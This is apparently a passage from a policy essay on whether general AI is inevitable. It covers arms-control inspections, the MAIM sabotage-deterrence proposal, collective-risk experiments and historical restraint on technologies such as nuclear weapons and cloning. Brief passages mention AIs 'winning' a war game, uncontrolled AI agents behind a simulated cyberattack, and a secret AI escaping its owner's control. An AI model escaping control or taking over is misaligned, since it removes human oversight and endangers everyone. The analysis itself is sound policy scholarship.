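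How much risk governments would accept is uncertain, even when they agree on the facts. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In the worked game, that limit would mean he regarded the catastrophe as over 300,000 times as bad as the prize was good. But Germany had surrendered before the test, so the race that prompted the project was over. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials still in a race could accept a risk of 10 per cent or more if they thought they would otherwise lose.

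### What inspectors would have to see

If trust is the obstacle, inspections could help, but they can also put the inspected state at risk. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. Coe and Vaynman's answer is a transparency-security tradeoff, in which an inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles, for example, also learns what else is there and how to attack it. If no inspection can show compliance without endangering the state, states may prefer to pay for the arms race.

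Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, think the severity of this tradeoff depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the army and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they see more secrets when the technology is everywhere. In their contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its uses are hard to tell apart and it is deeply embedded. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by giving it separate hardware. That might make some weapons easier to limit, but it would not stop anyone from building general AI for civilian use.

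Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. They are hopeful about a narrower one on superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centres that are easy to spot, and no economy would depend on a system that didn't yet exist. They also suggest keeping the computers that train such systems apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military ones.

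Katzke and Futerman are right that the narrower treaty would be easier to check, but they make the boundary between superintelligence projects and commercial AI look clearer than it is. Companies now train their most capable models to sell to programmers, banks and hospitals. A project to build superintelligence might look just like the training of next year's commercial model, at least until late in the process. Inspectors would then need a limit on something they could measure, such as compute, and that limit would have to cover some commercial models too. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less compute.

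Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might do the inspecting. A program could examine the code and commands in a data centre and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model. The parties could then erase the program, so it wouldn't remember what it had seen, as a human inspector would. They admit the proposal is speculative, and both sides would have to trust the program. If it worked, it would remove much of the tradeoff between checking compliance and protecting secrets.

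### Holding rivals back by sabotage

The argument from competition assumes that a country responds to its rival's progress by speeding up its own. It could also sabotage the rival's work. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

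The argument starts with a state that makes a bid for superintelligence. Its rivals are in danger whether it loses control of the system or keeps control and becomes a threat itself, so they have a reason to stop the project. They might begin with spying and go on to covert sabotage, such as bribing an employee to tamper with the training data. If that failed, they could openly hack the computers or the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The state could bury its data centres, but building them would then take three to five times as long, and the tunnels wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Each state can expect its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, so none has much reason to make one.

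In the worked game, a state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent gains 4.5 by racing alone. If its rival wrecks four projects in five and the state loses 2 each time, the expected payoff from racing is 0.2 × 4.5 − 0.8 × 2, or −0.7, and holding back is better. A state that expects sabotage therefore has reason to hold back even if it doesn't fear superintelligence or trust anyone. This is an advantage over a voluntary moratorium, which Hendrycks and colleagues reject because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and because, without inspections, each side would suspect the other of carrying on.

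*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM is already the default. If so, it has not yet deterred much, since companies in America and China continue to train more capable models. Perhaps rival governments don't yet see those models as bids for dominance. They may also not have agreed on what would count as one, in which case a state could make what its rivals consider a bid for dominance without knowing it.

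Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about escalation. Developers will improve their security, perhaps with AI's help, so sabotage that works today may stop working. If missiles became the only way to stop a project, each crisis would carry a risk of nuclear war, and a government might fire on a data centre because of a mistaken report. They also point out that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it, because a leader who doesn't expect an attack won't be deterred. They are undecided about whether deterrence is worth pursuing, because a race could also lead to nuclear war.

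Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that states would find it hard to deter sabotage of their AI projects by threatening to retaliate. A saboteur who expects never to be identified has little reason to fear retaliation, and a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker project to destroy the leader's. He adds that America's AI industry is large, spread out and privately owned, so a rival might struggle to disable it without a major attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that the threat of sabotage stays credible, whereas Mueller wants leaders in the race to remove weaknesses that might invite an attack.

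The political scientist James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that general AI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one blow. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. If he is right, losing the race would be bad but survivable, so a government would have less reason to race or to bomb a rival that did. Mueller warns, however, that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still strike first.

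Sabotage is also better suited to delaying general AI than to preventing it. Better chips and algorithms would make sabotage less effective over time, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, just as they would weaken a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They expect states that want more capable AI to accept inspections during the standoff, so that those states can eventually build such systems without provoking an attack.

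## Laboratory experiments and war games on races and restraint

Game theory predicts what people would do if they knew what they wanted and calculated well. Economists test these predictions by having volunteers, mostly students, play simple games for real money. In war games, people act as governments and companies in an invented crisis. Students playing for small sums may not behave as heads of government would, but their failures can show where restraint breaks down even among people who want it.

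### Paying to avert a shared disaster

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start. Five of the ten groups that faced a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

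Some of those failures were sensible. If a group met the target, a player who had paid a fair share of €20 kept €20. If a group paid nothing, each player would keep an average of €36 at a 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and only €4 at 90 per cent. So the groups at 10 per cent were right not to pay, and those at 50 per cent had nothing to gain by paying. This fits the models, in which restraint is worthwhile only if the danger is large enough relative to the sacrifice.

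The groups at 90 per cent are more worrying, because half of them failed even though everyone in them would have been five times better off if the group had succeeded. Their game was a kind of stag hunt in which the players could see each other's payments after every round but couldn't talk. Two governments could fail in the same way even if both feared general AI and neither wanted a race.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

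The students in that experiment knew exactly how much was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) withheld that information from some players. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip a player bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

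When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups bought so few that disaster was certain, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance of escaping it.

The reason is that an extra chip is worth much less to its buyer when the threshold is uncertain. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149, a player who spends €1 on the last chip saves €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, so with the usual €0.05 the player gets €0.20 for €1. The ten players together gain €2 from the chip, so uncertainty turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's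 dilemma, in which the group does best if everyone buys but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

By the same arithmetic, players should stop cooperating once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using ten groups for each of five ranges centred on 150 chips.

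| Threshold | Worth of an extra €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. Every group in the 140-to-160 condition failed. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those sessions and are not independent evidence.

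The players were less selfish than the theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the theory predicts that they would buy nothing, but many bought their ten cheap chips. They also made bigger promises when they were less likely to keep them. In the 2012 experiment, players who faced the widest range of possible thresholds proposed an average group target of 166 chips, compared with 152 when the threshold was known. Their groups then bought 77 chips, about half the 151 bought when the threshold was known.

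Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes a danger to everyone, so developers are in something like the bottom row of the table. Each new model adds a little risk by its developer's own estimate and brings a reward that is much easier to see. Their position may be worse, because players in the bottom row knew that every threshold from 100 to 200 was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty did the most damage when players didn't know the probabilities either, and experts disagree enormously about the probabilities for AI.

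Restraint in AI is also harder than cooperation in the chip game because no amount of restraint elsewhere makes up for one country building general AI, whereas the students could in principle buy more chips if one of them bought too few. A student who held back chips saved a few euros but won no power over the rest of the group, while a country that builds general AI might gain power over others. On the other hand, very few countries and companies can build frontier models, and unlike the students, they can negotiate for years and punish each other for cheating.

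Governments could try to get around the problem by writing an exact limit into a treaty, for example on the compute used in a training run, so that everybody knows where the line is. But a developer who went slightly over it would not suffer a disaster as a result, because the limit would only be a guess at where the danger starts. The other parties would have to punish violations themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about the climate, and recommend measures such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out of an agreement.

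### Warnings that come halfway through

People might learn more about the danger as they get closer to it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether this knowledge would come early enough to help. Their 240 participants, from a university in Western Australia, played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each participant began with $40 and would lose 90 per cent of what they had left if their group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Some of the groups given the range unexpectedly learned before the sixth round that it had narrowed.

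| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average paid by a group |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% | $119 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% | $101 |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 40% | $109 |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 70% | $124 |

The vague warning had almost no effect. The precise one raised payments in the second half of the game, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. The evidence that it saved groups from disaster is weaker, because with only ten groups in each condition, a difference between 70 and 30 per cent could be chance. Even with the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $22 per player needed to make the group completely safe. A group that paid the average total of $124 had about a one-in-three chance of losing nearly everything.

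This is mildly encouraging for anyone who, like Sharpe, wants governments to agree in advance on the warning signs that should trigger a pause, because a late warning can revive cooperation after a bad start. But the warning has to be precise, and AI researchers cannot locate the danger to within 10 per cent on any scale. An alarming test result is more likely to resemble the vague warning, from which people can learn that they are getting closer to the danger but not when to stop.

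### Talking to rivals and watching them

*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* observes that people tend to cooperate in stag hunts and similar games if they can talk and can see what the others are doing. Talk has a large effect in some of these games. In 1992 the economist Russell Cooper and three colleagues had pairs of strangers play a stag hunt repeatedly, with changing partners. In the second half of the sessions, pairs who couldn't communicate never reached the better outcome, while 53 per cent of pairs did when one player could announce a plan beforehand and 91 per cent did when both could.

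But in their game, a player who took the safe option earned the same whatever the partner did, and so had no reason to mislead anyone. A government that secretly meant to race would much prefer its rival to hold back, so it would promise restraint anyway. In a 2001 study, Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton gave players a similar motive to mislead, and talk became less effective. An American or Chinese promise to stop work on general AI would be closer to their version, which is a good reason to want inspections as well as summits.

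Letting players communicate can also change who pays. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, led by Alessandro Tavoni, in which a computer forced three players in each group to pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Once the players could choose, those who still had their money paid much less than the others. When players could make pledges, the richer ones promised to make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and many more groups avoided disaster. A country that led in AI and offered to share its discoveries with a laggard, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, would be asking the laggard for similar trust.

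Even messages that contain no promise can help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. The messages had no effect on free riders, but they made cooperative players less likely to give up when their group fell behind. So diplomacy that keeps everyone else cooperating might not sway a few determined racers.

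Watching a rival is useful mainly because it lets a player respond. In a 2005 paper, the economist Pedro Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas played once with ones that had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Players cooperated 9 per cent of the time in the single games and 38 per cent in the others, where a cheated partner could retaliate. This agrees with the models, in which inspections deter cheating only if they expose it early enough. But people cooperate less when they know that a round is the last, and a government that believed it was months from a decisive strategic advantage might well think it had reached that point.

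### Role-playing the race to general AI

None of these experiments mentions AI. War games do, and they let players invent their own moves rather than choose from an economist's list. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. By 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games over four years. They found that races made the simulated world less stable. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, because a team that couldn't protect its models would lose its lead. Sudden crises could also change the course of a game.

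Players often tried to cooperate, which counts against the idea that rivals will race whatever happens. But this is weak evidence about real rivals, because people who spend a day on an exercise about AI risk may be more worried than the average minister, and they lose nothing if a treaty ruins their fictional company. The facilitators also reported patterns they had noticed, without a comparison group. The game can't show whether general AI is inevitable, because its designers decided in advance how players could build more powerful AI.

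The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a similar exercise. It held roughly 25 of them while developing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race toward superintelligence, so the scenario and the games are not independent evidence for a race. By one player's account, two later games in this format differed mainly in which government was both competent and frightened. In the first, the American government led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the other game, where the Chinese government was the competent and frightened one and the American side behaved as people would normally expect. The player thought China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier calculation in which one worried state races anyway because its rival sees little danger.

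The organisers of both games decided in advance how frightened each government would be. The same players might have produced the opposite results with different instructions. A game master also has to decide within minutes whether a sabotage attempt works or a treaty inspection catches cheating, and these are among the most disputed questions in AI policy. War games are therefore good for finding moves and mistakes that planners had missed, but the number of games that end in a race would mostly reflect the designers' assumptions.

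RAND, an American policy research organisation, has used the format to study a crisis instead of a race. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise, each with 10 to 16 players chosen for their careers and experience. The players acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council during a huge cyberattack that nobody could trace. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out.

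The exercise had no Chinese team, so it couldn't show whether rivals would cooperate. It does bear on Sam Harris's hope that a Chernobyl-scale accident might frighten leaders into negotiating. Players favoured different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and those responses were incompatible. They therefore put great weight on tracing the attack quickly, but many doubted that the government could analyse the AI systems involved without help from private laboratories. If leaders blamed a rival for an accident, they could start a confrontation instead of the talks Harris hopes for.

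## Technologies that states and societies gave up, delayed or limited

Governments and scientists have often had to decide whether to pursue a dangerous technology, and they had far more at stake than the players in a war game. Their decisions test both main arguments for inevitability. If the argument from value is right, people should rarely pass up a technology that would bring them large benefits. If the argument from competition is right, they should almost never pass up one that would strengthen them against a rival.

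### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has made the broadest search for cases of restraint. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that people delayed for decades or centuries and others they considered and dropped. He has since reported about 160 candidate cases, with ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to general AI. He calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more investigation.

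Many of the delays Maas describes had nothing to do with danger. People wove cloth for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Even neural networks, the basis of today's frontier models, may have been delayed by decades because early hardware and funding favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write out the rules a machine follows. These cases are evidence that a technology's arrival can depend on accidents, but not that anyone can delay one on purpose. Some of the explanations are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but petrol cars could also go much farther without a long stop.

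Maas's other list is more relevant because it covers technologies that people deliberately gave up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust" over a battlefield. Treaties ended American attempts to control the weather in wartime. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than one would predict from rational self-interest and better than people at the time often expected.

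The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and eleven plausible ones it has not.

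Three examples are nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. Challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one for Covid until several vaccines had approval.

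AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially those backed by enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators might not survive the scandal. Regulators also have a reason to refuse approval, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something beneficial. A small group of scientists can also have great influence while a technology is young. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

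The group also says the main weakness of its cases is that it's often unclear who would have collected the money. Getting a vaccine a month earlier would have been worth a great deal to the world, but much less to Pfizer. The group estimates that the incentive might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. This matters for general AI because its developers expect to charge for it. A society that gives up a trillion dollars when nobody could have collected it may behave differently when a few companies can.

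### Nuclear weapons

Obsolete points out that when Altman said technology happens because it is possible, he was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. There are nine today, still fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970. His forecast was also a warning, and the low count is partly the result he was working for.

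Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled the six bombs it had made. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, which leaves 21 to 28 that never produced a bomb. The estimate counts both large industrial projects and some that hardly got beyond committee discussions.

States that gave up nuclear weapons programmes seldom did so mainly out of fear of the technology itself. Sweden planned a bomb in the 1950s and gave it up in the 1960s, when the cost threatened to take money from its other forces, many voters objected and its leaders expected American help in a war. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which they depended on for their defence. South Africa dismantled its bombs as the Cold War ended and its government tried to end the country's isolation. Libya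 traded its programme for relief from sanctions. Iraq was forced to stop. Israeli bombers destroyed a reactor in 1981, and a war and United Nations inspectors ended the rest of the programme ten years later.

Argentina and Brazil's agreement to inspect each other's nuclear programs is closer to what a treaty on general AI would require. The two countries were rivals, and under military governments each had pursued sensitive nuclear technology outside international inspection. After both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, their presidents visited each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 the two countries founded a joint agency whose inspectors check both sides. But neither country had a bomb or seriously expected the other to attack.

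The United States and the Soviet Union, meanwhile, built more than 60,000 warheads between them by the mid-1980s. The record is therefore strong evidence that some countries will forgo a powerful weapon they could build, but little evidence that the leading rivals will, and they are the ones who would have to hold back from general AI. The inevitability claim also needs only one builder, and the United States built nuclear weapons within about three years of starting in earnest.

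The first atomic bomb was less inevitable than it looks. The American project began out of fear that Germany would build one first, but by the middle of 1942 German officials had decided that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research effort. Without the war, physicists would still have known that a bomb was possible, but it's much less clear that a government would have paid for one in the 1940s.

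In 1946 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first, and the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that writers on AI have drawn from this. Zaidi and Dafoe see the years just after the war as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Boudreaux concludes that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

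Countries would avoid part of Baruch's problem if they reached an agreement on general AI before anyone had the technology, since nobody would have to disarm first. They would still face Boudreaux's problem, because Chinese negotiators would surely see that a treaty freezing AI at its present level would keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones.

The superpowers gave up some nuclear weapons that they could have had. The physicist Edward Teller proposed one with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and 200 times that of the largest bomb ever tested. No one built it. A country with thousands of ordinary hydrogen bombs lost little by not building one that could destroy a continent. Governments would be unlikely to show similar restraint with general AI unless they came to believe that less capable systems could do nearly everything they wanted.

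### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He did this without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, in the middle of an arms race. His advisers thought germs were unreliable in battle, because they act slowly and wind can spread them unpredictably. They also feared that poorer countries would copy a cheap weapon that could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. The United States gave up little, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

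The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, began secretly expanding its own programme within about two years of signing. Its Biopreparat organisation, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

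In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. AI Impacts gives the programme as the best example of a government secretly doing something that nearly everyone condemned.

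This case only partly supports the competition argument. Contrary to its prediction, the United States stopped alone and suffered no known military disadvantage. But the Soviet Union carried on, as Vinge would have expected. A similar breach of a treaty on general AI would be much worse. Apart from accidents, the Soviet germs stayed in storage and did no harm to most of the world, while a secret general AI might give its owner a decisive advantage or escape its owner's control.

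The convention still had some effect. No government now admits to having biological weapons, and hardly any has used them in war since 1945. The convention also limited the Soviet programme, because scientists who have to hide their work cannot publish it, recruit openly or buy equipment freely. Secrecy would slow an AI project too, though perhaps less, because a company can do excellent AI research without publishing anything.

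Inspecting for biological weapons poses a problem similar to the one Vaynman and Volpe described for AI. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and to find out which, an inspector must look closely at a plant's commercial secrets. This was one reason the United States gave for rejecting a proposed inspection system in 2001.

### Human cloning and gene-edited children

After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many people expected a human clone within a few years. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* collects their predictions from old issues of *Wired*. Richard Seed, a physicist who wanted to open a cloning business, wrote in 1998 that cloning was inevitable and that if he didn't do it, someone else would. According to a February 2001 cover story, someone would clone a human within the next twelve months. The president of a biotechnology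 company said it had probably happened already because it was "too bloody easy".

No one has credibly reported a cloned human since. In Borretti's terms, human cloning was not 1-inevitable or even 25-inevitable. Technical difficulty is part of the reason, as it took 277 attempts to produce Dolly. But Chinese scientists announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a human is probably now possible.

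Karpf thinks the forecasters wrongly pictured science as a lone genius breaking the rules and everyone else having to adapt. An attempt would need a team, most of whom would lose their careers if the university found out. It would also need years of funding, which private investors seldom provide for basic research. Governments had cut off public funding and in many countries banned the procedure, so the money and the researchers went elsewhere.

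Karpf applies the same reasoning to Altman's forecasts of general AI, but most of what stopped the cloners is missing in AI. AI companies have private investors willing to spend enormous sums on uncertain research, their staff become rich and famous if they succeed, and the work is legal. Karpf's explanation therefore accounts well for how a society can stop a technology, but it gives little reason to expect that general AI will be stopped under present laws. There was also little demand for clones. Barnett and colleagues point out that cloning offered little military or economic advantage, and nearly all parents are content to have children in other ways.

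Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, has more potential customers. It might spare families a severe genetic disease, and some parents would pay for taller or cleverer children if editing could produce them. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, partly because there are safer ways to protect a child from HIV. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

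His experiment showed that professional norms do not stop every scientist, but it did not start a rush to follow him. In a 2020 survey of policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, American law has kept the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. China tightened its rules after the scandal and in 2024 issued guidelines against clinical use.

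In 2026 the restraint still depends on national laws and professional disapproval rather than a global treaty. No other scientist has publicly shown that they have repeated He's experiment, but the restraint is under more strain than the ban on cloning. Several start-ups want to develop the technology, and one, Preventive, said in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to find out whether the technology could be made safe. The same year, three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. The restraint looks more like a delay than a permanent halt.

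### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test of the argument from value, because it works and is very valuable. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply about 56 per cent of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20 per cent. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has raised the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold, and that limits on nuclear power cost some countries tens of billions of dollars a year and lead to thousands of deaths from coal smoke.

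Local protests against particular plants grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to close its reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, and shut the last three in 2023. AI Impacts remarks that Chernobyl made a strong case for designing reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as a reason to have none. Sam Harris hopes that an AI accident on that scale would get governments to negotiate. If people reacted as they did to nuclear accidents, it might also lead to a much cruder ban than the experts wanted, though perhaps only in some countries.

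Restraint also reinforced itself, because a technology usually gets cheaper as engineers build more of it. If each doubling of total capacity cuts the cost of a plant by 20 per cent, five doublings cut it to about 33 per cent of the original (0.8⁵). A country that stops building forgoes that saving, and the high price becomes another reason not to build. Reactor costs fell in the usual way until about 1970, then stopped falling as regulation and opposition grew.

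A ban can slow the improvements that would undermine it, which partly answers the worry that any ban gets easier to break over time. This effect would be weaker for general AI, because chips would keep improving for permitted uses and researchers may be able to make an AI system more capable without selling it. AI Impacts is unsure how much limits on deployment would slow development.

But the world never came close to halting nuclear power. About thirty countries run reactors, France gets most of its electricity from them and China is building more than any other country. The restraint is also weakening. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the electricity from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, to supply its data centres. For fifty years some rich democracies gave up a large part of a valuable technology, to their own disadvantage, while other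 countries carried on. They could do so because coal, gas and later renewables supplied the electricity they needed, and because no rival's cheap electricity put them at risk of conquest.

### Mirror-image bacteria

The most recent case is mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet built. Many of life's molecules, such as proteins and DNA, come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise one and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had been working toward mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody try to make mirror bacteria and that funders not pay for the attempt.

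The example of mirror bacteria is encouraging because the scientists acted on theory alone, at least a decade before they thought anyone could succeed. It shows that foresight, and not only the disasters Harris describes, can sometimes lead people to give up a technology. But these scientists gave up little, since chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living cell, and no company had a mirror bacterium to sell. AI researchers would have found it easier to follow their example in 2010 than in 2026.

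### The cases side by side

The entries below are rough judgements, with general AI added for comparison.

| Technology | Military value | Economic value | Who could build it | Ease of verification | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Almost none | About 40 countries | Moderate, since fuel plants are large | Limit on spread; nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | None | Dozens of countries | Hard | Limit on use; one huge secret breach |
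| Human cloning | Almost none | Small | Dozens of laboratories | Hard | Halt |
| Heritable gene editing | Small | Possibly large | Hundreds of laboratories | Hard | Delay, with one known breach |
| Nuclear power | Small | Large | Dozens of countries | Easy | Halt in a few countries, limit in others |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Doubtful | Small | Nobody yet | Hard | Halt before anyone could succeed |
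| General AI | Possibly decisive | Very large | Nobody yet; a few companies are closest | Easy for the largest data centres, hard for what they run | Undecided |

How much people wanted each technology explains the pattern better than how easily a halt could be verified. People gave up human cloning almost completely because few wanted it, but they only limited or delayed technologies that many wanted. Ease of verification does not fit the pattern, since human cloning is the clearest halt in the table even though the world's fertility clinics are hard to inspect, and nuclear power was halted less clearly even though anyone can see a power station.

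The table has no case in which the leading rivals both gave up, in advance, a weapon that each believed to be decisive, which is roughly what stopping general AI would require. This is weaker evidence that general AI is inevitable than it sounds, because governments have seldom faced the choice. Few weapons looked decisive before anyone had built one. The atomic bomb did, but it was developed during a world war.

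### What the collections leave out

Maas's list of cases of restraint may be too short, because some cases go unnoticed. He argues that everyone remembers frightening new weapons and failed treaties, while a weapon nobody built is at best an obscure footnote. Even when records survive, later writers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could have.

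Maas, in *No True Scotland*, adds an example of how evidence of past technology can disappear. In the second century the Kushans, who ruled what is now Peshawar, built wooden towers that by some accounts stood 400 to 700 feet high. Lightning burned them down, and little remains of them, unlike the stone monuments of Rome. Maas also objects to dismissing all premodern cases because those societies were not properly technological, since he thinks none of the usual tests for a technological society draws a defensible line. He is right that excluding awkward cases would make determinism impossible to refute. But the economist Robert Heilbroner, whom he quotes, had a good reason to treat capitalist countries differently, because market competition steers their inventors much more firmly than anything did in ancient China or Rome. General AI is a product of that kind of competition, so evidence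 from the past century should count for more.

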